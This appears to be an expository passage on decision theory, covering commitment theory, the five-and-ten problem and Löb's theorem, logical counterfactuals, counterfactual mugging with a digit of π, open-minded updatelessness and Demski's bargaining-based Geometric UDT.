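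In *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier argued that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt. His constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, even when she could gain by cheating them. If others can read her disposition well enough, she gets opportunities to cooperate that a straightforward maximizer doesn't, so she is better off having that disposition. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed this precedent.

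In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier added a limit: an agent should continue with a plan only if she expects to do better by continuing than she would have done had she never adopted it. The limit allows the hitchhiker to pay, because paying $1,000 and living is better than having had no plan and dying. It also allows the person who sees a full transparent box to follow her plan. But someone who has lost the toss in counterfactual mugging would have been $100 richer without a plan to pay, and someone facing MacAskill's bomb would have been alive without a plan to take Left. The limit therefore supports following through in the persuasive cases but not in the alarming ones. However, an agent who accepts it could not win the $10,000 when the coin lands heads, because a Predictor would foresee that she would not pay after losing the toss.

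Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, had it been able to. Because this commitment is hypothetical, the agent needs no actual plan or existing disposition, and the advice also covers people whom the problem takes by surprise. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* calls Meacham's theory FDT's closest academic relative and says the two give the same advice, apart from differences over counterfactuals. Both theories would have a person in Bomb choose to burn, and both call that choice rational.

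### Commitment as a separate subject

The 2026 post keeps the advice without calling it rational by recommending that readers immediately make a "great commitment" always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Making it seems plainly worthwhile, since by definition it covers the beneficial commitments. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that is useful.

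The hitchhiker who has made the great commitment still wishes at the cash machine that he could keep the money. He pays because he has become someone who keeps the commitment, which is also why the driver stopped for him. He doesn't need to believe that paying affects the driver's earlier decision.

In the post's version of Bomb, the predictor forecasts exactly what the agent does on seeing the bomb, and a clean-up job replaces the $100 fee. The committed agent weeps, looks for a way out, and then takes Left out of loyalty to his earlier self. He is easier to understand than an agent who calmly calculates that the box ought to be empty. According to the post, whether a real person could do this is a question for psychology.

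MacAskill makes a similar proposal within CDT. His global CDT uses causal expected utility to evaluate acts, characters and rules separately, so betraying a partner in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though being a cooperator is the right character. This removes much of the dispute over the hitchhiker. The reframing post objects that global CDT won't cover a problem nobody anticipated, because the agent had no chance to form a suitable character before learning the facts. The great commitment is meant to cover every such problem in advance.

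The great commitment shares the limits of the earlier commitments Stastny discussed. It can't influence a forecast made before it, though the author thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been modelling their uncommitted selves closely enough to notice the difference. It also gives an uncommitted person who sees a full box no reason to leave the $1,000, which is what Meacham and the functional decision theorists tell her to do.

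It also leaves the agent's counterfactuals unspecified. To work out what it would have been good to commit to, an agent needs to know how other people's forecasts would have differed if she had made that commitment. The post treats this as a separate question for decision theory proper. Its author doesn't ultimately accept the commitment reading either, and thinks that any full justification for acting this way will have to deal with the metaphysics that reading tries to avoid.

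## The five-and-ten problem and counterfactuals about one's own algorithm

An updateless agent asks what would follow if its algorithm returned one output instead of another. The algorithm returns only one output on any given input, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible, and decision theorists call one about the output of a computation a logical counterfactual. Dai left such conditionals to what he called "mathematical intuition", and functional decision theory requires a graph that already contains them. Researchers who tried to compute these counterfactuals found that an agent offered a choice between $5 and $10 could take the $5.

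Some counterpossibles seem easy to judge. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, observe that people can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose answers are easy to check were also easy to solve). This would still make sense after someone proved that P and NP differ. But in standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so after that proof, supposing that P equals NP would imply both that encryption would fail and that it would be safe.

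### Why an agent might take the $5

Suppose a program A can read its own source code and that of U, a program describing its surroundings. A's goal is to make U return as large a number as possible.

- U runs A. It returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10.
- A spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

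This rule can go wrong even though $5 is the worse choice, because its "if" is the simple conditional of logic, which is true whenever its first half is false, as in Goodman's butter example. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P, and A finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, as P requires. The claim about what happens if A returns 10 is also true, because A doesn't return 10.
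4. So if P is provable, P is true.

The argument so far shows only that the mistake would justify itself if A made it. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that A will make it. The theorem applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

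Even a trustworthy system of this kind cannot prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P. If P is "0 = 1", that sentence amounts to "this system never proves that 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this about itself would also prove that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

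The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of P.
2. So if L is provable, P is provable. We assumed that the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", so if L is provable, P is true.
3. But that is exactly what L states, so we have now proved L. Since L is provable, P is true, and the system has proved it.

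In the five-and-ten problem, steps 1 to 4 rely only on the source code of A and U, so the system can carry them out and therefore proves P. Given enough time, A finds the proof and takes the $5. Everything A has proved is true, so thinking for longer won't reveal an error.

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, following work by Andrew Critch. The paper applies it to a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies play each other, finding a proof that they will cooperate would make them cooperate, and both find such a proof if the search limit is large enough.

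*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already used Löb's theorem to show that programs that read each other's code can cooperate. A self-fulfilling proof can therefore help or harm an agent, depending on what the agent does when it finds one.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes changing the logic instead. It argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. This would block the derivation above, but it wouldn't give the agent a way to work out what to expect if it took the $10. An agent that learned in some other way that it would take the $5 could still derive any conclusion about what would happen if it took the $10.

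### Is the example rigged?

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent of this kind isn't really trying to maximise anything, because its designer has hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary statement. Program A is indeed biased, since it takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. The result would be more worrying if it also affected an agent without this bias.

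Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that self-fulfilling proofs can be a problem for updateless agents. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, then built an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent checks a proof that another program gives it. If the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, the agent performs that act. Otherwise it works out what to do by itself.

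The program supplying the proofs searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields 5 and that not taking it yields at most 5. If the program finds one, the agent takes the $5, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, so the program finds it. The agent therefore loses $5 by following a valid argument. Slepnev concluded that checking that proofs are valid does not make their source safe to use.

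A proof search can also go wrong by accident. An agent that tries short proofs first will usually take the $10, because it can derive what each choice pays from U in a few lines. But if U does a long calculation before paying out the $10, an ordinary proof has to follow that calculation while the spurious one can skip it, so the agent may find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ended in a payment of 0, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice for a bad reason.

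### Slepnev's 2010 agent

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Slepnev described an agent that avoids the trap in simple cases. The agent searches for every proof, up to a maximum length, of a statement of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u", then returns the act with the highest u it has found.

From the world program for Newcomb's problem alone, the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so it takes one box. "If the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000" has a false first half, yet the agent never concludes that two-boxing would yield some absurd sum. A reader spelled out why:

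1. Suppose the agent also proved that two-boxing yields some amount other than $1,000. Two-boxing would then lead to a contradiction, so the agent could prove that it won't take both boxes.
2. From that, it could prove that two-boxing yields any amount at all, including ten million dollars.
3. It would therefore take both boxes, after proving that it wouldn't.
4. So if the agent's proof system is consistent, and the search goes far enough to include these steps, it finds only the figure of $1,000.

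Another reader asked why the agent can't follow this reasoning itself, conclude that it will take one box, and then derive nonsense about taking both. It can't because step 4 assumes the system is consistent, which the system can't prove. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a follow-up from the same year, observes that the consequences of untaken acts therefore look to the agent like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, although they aren't.

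The method depends on the search limit, because the argument no longer rules out spurious proofs if the genuine ones are too long to find. Slepnev later complained that the limit was a "magic constant" that nobody could derive from the decision problem. He also noted that the method works only for an agent's reasoning about itself. If the agent reasons about another program in the same way, it may prove what that program will do and then be able to prove anything about what would happen if the program did something else.

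Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. A commenter considered a world that pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition gives 99% probability to both "act 1 pays 1" and "act 2 pays 5", again using the simple conditional. The agent chooses act 2 and gets 5. The first conditional is then true because the agent didn't choose act 1, and the second is true because act 2 does pay 5. One reply noted that such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". A designer who graded the intuition on how much probability it gave to true statements would rate it highly.

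### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

In 2011, Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a way to rule out spurious proofs without an arbitrary search limit. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent an imaginary device that reports whether any program eventually stops, and so whether any statement has a proof in a system S. The agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent won't perform some act, perform that act immediately.
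2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that S proves would follow from it. If some act has no such payoff, give up.
3. Perform the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, S can prove from U that taking the $10 yields 10. If S also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, so S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S proves only truths, so S assigns exactly one payoff to each act, and the agent takes the $10.

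The agent never has to carry out its strange threat as long as S is sound. The threat prevents S from proving which act the agent will choose, so S cannot rule out any act. The agent is still deterministic, and a stronger system can prove what it will do.

No physical computer can have a halting oracle, so *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) replaces the oracle with a finite search. The agent first finds proofs of what each act yields. If the longest of these has length L, it then searches up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, for a proof that it won't perform some act. If it finds such a proof, it performs that act. The length limit now depends on the problem rather than on a number the programmer chooses.

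The rule still leaves an agent without advice when S can't prove what some act would yield. According to Slepnev, this often happens in games where the players have different payoffs or run different programs. The rule can also make the agent too cautious, as in Troll Bridge, a case from the discussion under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, but if it crosses because of step 1, a troll will destroy the bridge and the agent will get −10.

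Suppose S proved that crossing yields −10. If the agent crossed anyway, it could only be because S had also proved that the agent wouldn't cross, triggering step 1, and the troll would destroy the bridge. So if S proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. S can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing yields −10. The agent therefore doesn't cross, even though a sound S would never have triggered step 1 and the bridge was safe.

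### Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that identifies an agent's best act from a description of the agent and its world. The procedure had to define what "best" means, but it didn't have to be practical. They tested two designs on a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

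They began with a graph like Salamon's, in which the agent sets its algorithm's output for every copy at once. The agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

To build this graph, someone has to recognise when two physical machines run the same algorithm, even if one of them runs it in an unfamiliar programming language or in deliberately obscure code. They also have to find imperfect copies. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If the graph contained arrows only to exact copies, the agent would defect.

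The graph also needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects others. The effect is clear for a program that runs the agent's code and copies the result. It is much less clear for a program that never refers to the agent but tends to match it, or for a person who decides using a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein found no account of how changing one logical fact could affect another.

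If someone had such an account, they argue, the graph would be unnecessary, because the environment is itself an algorithm that contains the agent. One could simply ask what that larger algorithm would compute if the agent's output were different. Their other design, proof-based UDT, therefore uses no graph. It lists the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, looks for an act that provably leads to it. It returns the first act it finds. In the dilemma against a copy, the search goes like this:

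| Outcome | Act | Is there a proof that the act leads to this outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperate | No |
| 3 | Defect | No, because the copy would defect too |
| 2 | Cooperate | Yes, so the agent cooperates |

The procedure never has to locate the agent in its environment, since any proof about the outcome will depend on wherever the agent's program occurs. Starting with the best outcome also protects the agent in the five-and-ten problem. A spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0 does no harm, because the agent looks first for an act that yields 10. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't take the $5, it could also prove that taking the $5 yields 10, and it might then take the $5 after proving that it wouldn't. This can't happen in a sound system, which proves only true statements. Searching in this order therefore protects the agent in much the same way as playing chicken.

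Like the 2011 model, proof-based UDT needs a halting oracle, and it fails when the outcome depends on chance or when arithmetic is too weak to prove what an act leads to. Soares and Fallenstein were more troubled by what happened when they applied it to other agents. Suppose a program always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". When the procedure evaluates the program's possible acts, it might consider "Medium" first. Because the program provably never returns "Medium", it is vacuously provable that returning "Medium" yields 3, so the procedure recommends "Medium".

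This error doesn't arise when the agent runs the procedure to make its own choice, but it suggests that the procedure doesn't capture what makes an act best. "High" was clearly best for the program, even though it was never going to return it. Proof-based UDT gives a good answer about itself only because it can't prove in advance what it will do.

### Conditioning on an act of probability zero

An evidential agent uses conditional probabilities instead of proofs, but it has a similar problem if it knows its own choice. Suppose it is certain to take the $5. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the $10 is then 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent leaves undefined options out of the comparison, it does whatever it was already certain it would do, so it takes the $5. Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that an evidential agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about its own choice can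 end up doing anything.

Giving every act a nonzero probability doesn't solve the problem, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse option and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose a damaged agent needs $20 worth of repairs. Taking the $10 is then evidence of damage and has a conditional value of $10 − $20 = −$10, while taking the $5 is worth $5. The agent therefore takes the $5 and has no reason to revise its estimate. The conditional probability is defined, but the resulting estimate for taking the $10 includes the cost of repairing damage that taking it wouldn't cause.

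A designer could instead make the agent occasionally try each option at random, in a way it can't predict, and learn from the results. This works for the $5 and the $10. It fails in a repeated Newcomb's problem if the Predictor knows the agent's usual choice but can't foresee the random trials. An agent that usually takes both boxes will get nothing when it tries one-boxing, since the Predictor expected two-boxing. An agent that usually takes one box will get $1,001,000 whenever it tries two-boxing. Both learn that two-boxing pays better and settle on a policy that earns $1,000 a round. The random trials show what happens when the agent departs from its usual choice, but they don't show how changing that usual choice would change what the Predictor expects.

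An agent that knows its own code but is uncertain what the code will output can still fail the five-and-ten problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this for an agent that uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about them.

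A commenter under *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* suggests treating conditional probability as basic, as the philosopher Alan Hájek recommends, rather than defining it as a ratio. The agent could then have a sensible belief about what happens if it takes the $5 even when it is certain it won't. This removes the division by zero, but the agent's designer still has to decide which beliefs count as sensible.

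### What an account would have to provide

These failures give a fairly clear idea of what a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals would have to do.

- It would assign a value to every available act, including acts the agent can prove it won't perform, and the value wouldn't depend on that proof.
- It would trace the effects of a changed output through disguised copies, imperfect copies and people who merely predict the agent.
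- It would work with probabilities as well as proofs.
- It would give correct advice about other agents, such as the program that always returns "Low".

Soares and Fallenstein add that if an algorithm returned something it doesn't in fact return, some law of logic would have to fail. A full account would include which law fails and what else changes as a result, but they aren't sure that this question has an answer.

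Recent work meets some of these demands. In ordinary game theory, a player who considers a different act assumes that the other players' policies stay the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption. When an agent considers an act that has probability zero under its own policy, it infers that it is in a different universe from the one it believed in, and uses its prior over universes to predict how others would respond. The paper shows that two players can then cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. This approach gives the zero-probability act a value that depends on the prior, so the cosmic-ray problem would return if the prior treated taking the $10 as evidence of damaged circuits.

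On the standard closest-worlds account of counterfactuals, "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" is true, because squaring the circle is impossible. Philosophers who reject this result usually add impossible worlds, but those worlds may obey no logic at all. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) separate worlds that break only metaphysical laws from worlds that break logic itself. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, for example, but someone who supposes that it had atomic number 50 can still reason classically and conclude that it would be a metal.

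An agent's supposition about its own output might fit in the middle layer, since it contradicts arithmetic but not classical logic. But the agent would have to give up some part of arithmetic to avoid a contradiction, and Huang and Wen's system doesn't determine which part. Their models include a function that picks out the relevant worlds for each supposition. A decision-maker needs to know which worlds the function picks, but the logic restricts the function without fully specifying it.

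*Addressing decision theory's simulation problem*, written during the MATS research programme, starts from how people think about acts they won't perform. A cook is almost certain not to put her hand on a hot stove, yet she knows what would happen if she did, and that is why she doesn't. The post suggests that an agent could model its counterfactual self as another agent, using the methods it already uses to predict others. Its author admits that this postpones the problem, because an agent that knows another program's code well enough, such as the code of the program that always returns "Low", may be unable to make sense of that program acting differently.

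### Doubts that there is a correct answer

Logical counterfactuals may be hard to define because there is nothing to define. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* calls this "counterfactual nonrealism". On this view, an agent performs one act and sees one result, and there is no fact about what would have happened otherwise. While the agent deliberates, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use conditionals such as "if I take the $10, I get $10". Once it knows its choice, the conditionals about the other options become trivially true and useless.

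This explains why proof-based UDT works for an agent's own choice and fails for the program that always returns "Low", since an outside observer already knows what that program does. The post acknowledges the drawback that two observers who know different amounts may disagree about whether an agent chose well, with no fact to settle the matter. The nonrealist still needs protection against spurious proofs, because an agent that becomes certain of a bad choice too early will find conditionals to support it.

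People who reject nonrealism point out that humans don't have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may struggle to say what the world would be like if she took the $5, and may conclude that she would have to be blind to do it, but she still takes the $10. Calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain how she manages this, or how to build a program that does the same.

The post's preferred alternative is "policy-dependent source code". Suppose a robot reads its code, sees that it is program A, and turns left, as program A always does here. What would have happened if it had turned right? Since program A can't turn right here, the robot should conclude that its code would have been different, say program B, and that its programmers would have written B. The imagined world is then logically consistent but has a different past, as in Salamon's change to Joe's brain before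 the scan. The post connects this approach with updateless theory, because the code the robot finds depends on its whole policy. It connects nonrealism with timeless theory, which updates.

A critic in the comments argues that consistency isn't enough. Suppose turning left has always paid $10 and turning right $5. The most plausible worlds in which the robot's programmers made it turn right may be very unlike ours, and in some of them turning right may pay $100. The robot might then turn right because it imagined being in one of those worlds. The post's author replies that it is stranger still to suppose that a program built to maximise money would turn right when left pays more. He compares the new difficulty to the smoking lesion, where an act is also evidence about what kind of agent performs it. The critic found the approach more plausible after this exchange, but still expected the robot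 to turn right too often.

There may be several acceptable ways to imagine a program returning a different output, and people reasonably disagree about which to use in Newcomb's problem. But as the critic's example shows, any method that leads an agent to take $5 when it could have had $10 is bad by the agent's own standards. So a sceptic who gives up on a uniquely correct method still has to say which methods to exclude.

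## Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin

An agent that doesn't know its own output is uncertain about a mathematical fact. It may be uncertain about many others, and the Predictor can use one of them in place of a coin. Suppose you name a random number around a trillion, and the Predictor then explains that it will use the digit of π at that position. Because you chose the position before hearing the rules, the Predictor can't have picked a digit to suit itself. If the digit is odd, it asks you for $100. If the digit is even, it gives you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay if the digit were odd. It then tells you, truthfully, that the digit is odd.

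### Which beliefs about π belong in the prior

An agent that has never calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. An agent that has calculated the digit knows it is odd, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Telling both agents not to update doesn't make them agree. The second agent can ignore everything it has observed and still know the digit, because it calculated it. As with a biased coin, an agent facing a perfect Predictor pays if its prior probability of losing is below about 0.99. An agent that has run a quick but unreliable calculation could have a prior above or below that threshold.

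| What the prior includes | Probability of odd | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| A rough calculation | 0.98 | $102 |
| A better calculation | 0.995 | −$49.50 |
| The digit itself | 1 | −$100 |

With a physical coin, the prior is whatever the agent believed before the toss. The digit was always odd, so there is no equivalent moment before its parity was settled. An ideal reasoner in standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so it would refuse to pay. Only an agent with limited computing power can have a prior that favors paying, and someone has to decide at what point in its calculations to take that prior.

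Dai's algorithm does not by itself determine whether the agent pays. A world program for this game calculates a digit of π and runs only one branch, so the agent's uncertainty about the branch comes from its "mathematical intuition". The agent refuses to pay if the intuition has time to calculate the digit before the agent compares its options, and pays otherwise.

The Predictor's claim about what it would have done if the digit had been even is also peculiar. The digit couldn't have been even, so on the closest-worlds account an honest Predictor could say anything about that case. An agent that doesn't yet know the digit can avoid the problem by treating the offer as an ordinary promise about what the Predictor will do if the digit turns out to be even.

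If the Predictor used the first digit of π, which is 3, few people would pay on the grounds that it might have been even. Paying seems more reasonable for a digit that nobody has calculated. The values of both digits are mathematically necessary, so the difference lies in what people already know. An agent is *logically updateless* if it keeps its old probabilities even for mathematical statements it has since settled.

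### What an agent loses by ignoring what it learns

Knowing the digit may be useful outside the Predictor's game. Suppose an agent expects either that game, with probability 0.05, or a quiz that pays $1,000 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent can compare three policies.

| Policy | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Calculate the digit and use it in both situations | $950.00 |
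| Never use the digit | $722.50 |
| Use it in the quiz but pay the Predictor anyway | $1,197.50 |

The third policy is best, and an updateless agent can adopt it. The agent can learn the digit and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted, just as it lets the colour of a ball affect its next prediction.

But the agent can plan this way only for situations it foresees. For the rest, it needs a general rule about which facts may influence its actions. The more facts the rule excludes, the more useful commitments the agent keeps, but the less it benefits from learning. It can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would already depend on what it had learned. For example, an agent that knows the digit is odd would choose to use that fact and keep the $100.

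The many possible rules between ignoring everything and ignoring nothing don't form a single scale. If one agent ignores coin tosses but uses digits of π, and another does the reverse, neither is more updateless than the other.

The trade-off matters most when agents try to predict each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, provided the other driver hasn't done so first. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), worry that such "commitment races" could push early AI systems into binding themselves before they have thought carefully. Even thinking about the other driver can put a driver at a disadvantage, because if she concludes that he won't swerve, she has a reason to swerve, and he may foresee this. But if both drivers commit early to avoid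 that disadvantage, they crash.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

One compromise is to let an agent update on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent pays when a physical coin lands tails but refuses once it has calculated that the digit is odd. If a mathematical mistake leads it to adopt a foolish policy, it won't keep following that policy after correcting the mistake.

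The agent loses the $4,950 that paying was worth before the calculation. It can recover some of this by binding itself before it calculates, but only if it expects the game. The compromise also doesn't leave the agent entirely free to think. If it has heard that the digit is odd but hasn't worked it out, it still pays. By its current probabilities, it does better as the kind of agent that answers the Predictor without checking.

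The line between calculation and observation is also unclear. Suppose one agent works out the digit and another reads it in a printed table. Both have good grounds for believing the same fact, but under the compromise the first refuses to pay and the second pays, because it learned the digit by observation. Using a pocket calculator raises a similar problem. A designer could classify these sources one by one, but W. V. Quine and other philosophers have doubted that there is a sharp boundary between truths of logic and meaning and truths about the world.

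The compromise also leaves the agent open to exploitation in Chicken. If the agent can work out from the other driver's program that he will never swerve, it updates on that result and swerves. This avoids a crash but rewards opponents who commit without thinking.

### Revising a prior that left something out

Macé and colleagues consider a different kind of ignorance, in which an agent has never thought of a possibility, rather than giving it the wrong probability. For example, a player might discover a rule of a board game halfway through. Updating can't help, because conditional probability only redistributes belief among possibilities the agent already has in mind. An agent that ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan is *closed-minded*. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy under that prior.

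They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees his move before making her own. He can foresee her whole policy and responds in the way best for him. Alice gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. At first, she thinks the predictor must be of this normal kind, so she adopts a policy of never swerving, expecting him to foresee this and swerve.

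Instead, he drives straight at her. She realizes that he might be a "crazy" predictor, who never swerves whatever her policy is. If c is the probability she should have given this at the outset, her two main policies are worth

- Never swerve: c × (−10) + (1 − c) × 0 = −10c
- Swerve if he doesn't: −1

Alice should swerve when c is above 0.1. If she thinks her original prior should have treated both kinds of predictor as equally likely, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice would drive on.

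Open-mindedness is still very different from updating. Suppose Alice decides that c should have been 0.05. Never swerving is then worth −0.5, so she drives on, even though the predictor in front of her must be crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She will crash because never swerving does better in the more likely case, where the predictor is normal. Someone who thinks it irrational to take the box with the bomb will object to this too.

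A normal predictor can also take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If he foresees that his unexpected refusal to swerve will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve herself, he refuses. Macé and colleagues consider a second version of the theory, in which an agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would let an adversary gain in this way. Alice then never swerves, and she loses 5 on average instead of 1 if the two kinds of predictor are equally likely. They show that no theory can always avoid both exploitation and policies that look bad by the revised prior. They prefer the first version, which accepts some exploitation.

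The proposal by Macé and colleagues helps an agent that has overlooked a possibility, but it doesn't settle the case of the digit. The agent knew from the start that the digit might be odd or even, so calculating it reveals no new possibility. Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty and how to choose the revised prior for later work. A popular suggestion for choosing the prior is to give the new possibility some probability while keeping the relative probabilities of the old ones. They note other philosophers' objection that discovering a possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

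### Letting old evidence count

Abram Demski defended open-minded updatelessness in 2024. Its general aim, according to the topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, is to let the agent make some changes to its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The case for allowing changes is easier to see if the Predictor returns every week and uses the same coin toss each time.

If paying once was worth $4,950 judged by the prior, paying every week is worth $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent never stops. After 100 weeks, it has lost $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads. Someone who paid happily in the first week may feel foolish by then, especially if the Predictor is using a digit of π. A committed updateless theorist can reply that nothing relevant has changed since the first week, which is correct judged by the prior.

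The objection is stronger when the prior is poor. An agent that has to learn about its world needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.01 to living among lizards who pay $1,000,000 to anyone who would refuse the Predictor on Earth. Refusing is then worth $10,000, and paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The updateless agent therefore refuses on Earth, even after a lifetime of evidence that it doesn't live among lizards. The rival who rewards refusal caused the same problem, but here the problem comes from the broad prior that the agent needed in order to learn. An agent that updates can also start with silly beliefs, but evidence can correct them.

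One remedy is to delay updating, so that every observation counts eventually. An agent might, for example, update its original prior only on what it learned more than a year ago. If the Predictor keeps using the same toss, the agent pays for a year, losing $5,200, and then stops. If the Predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because the latest result is never old enough to count. The agent could apply the same delay to what it learns about digits of π. The delay lets it revise any belief while still keeping its recent commitments.

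The agent would still prefer, by its original prior, to bind itself to pay forever. This is a serious objection only if a fully updateless agent would have no similar wish to change itself. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent keeps it over time, including when it modifies itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless theory and studies the conditions under which they hold. One obvious difficulty is correlation. A person who programs a machine may reason much as other people do, while the machine, acting centuries later, may reason more like other machines. The person might therefore not want the machine to act on correlations that she never shared.

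### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) offers a more definite proposal. He starts with an AI that has to find out what humans value. Its designers think humans value either puppies or rainbows and give each a probability of one half. The AI can find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Anything else is worth 0.

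Updateless decision theory works well if each hypothesis about human values applies only to the world in which it is true. Making whatever humans value then has an average worth of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows. But human values may also cover what happens in worlds where humans value something else, which Demski calls being "nosy". In that case, what the AI does in both worlds matters under each hypothesis.

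| The AI's policy | Worth if humans value puppies | Worth if humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless AI now always makes rainbows, even after it has learned that humans value puppies. Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain instead. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do, which is worth 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over this default (the Nash bargaining solution). Here, extra rainbows in one world mean fewer puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, and each gets its default value.

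An exchange can sometimes increase the value for both hypotheses. Suppose rainbows made in the puppy world are worth 300 to the rainbow hypothesis, and puppies made in the rainbow world are worth 200 to the puppy hypothesis, with the other values unchanged. Making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world then yields 200 instead of 90 for the puppy hypothesis and 300 instead of 100 for the rainbow hypothesis. An updating AI would not make this exchange.

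The bargained result still maximizes expected utility, but under what Demski calls a "fair" prior instead of the designers' honest one. In the nosy example, the fair prior raises the probability of puppies from one half to 10/19, which exactly offsets their lower worth. The agent may therefore revise the weight of each hypothesis, which helps when an honest prior would let one hypothesis override another completely.

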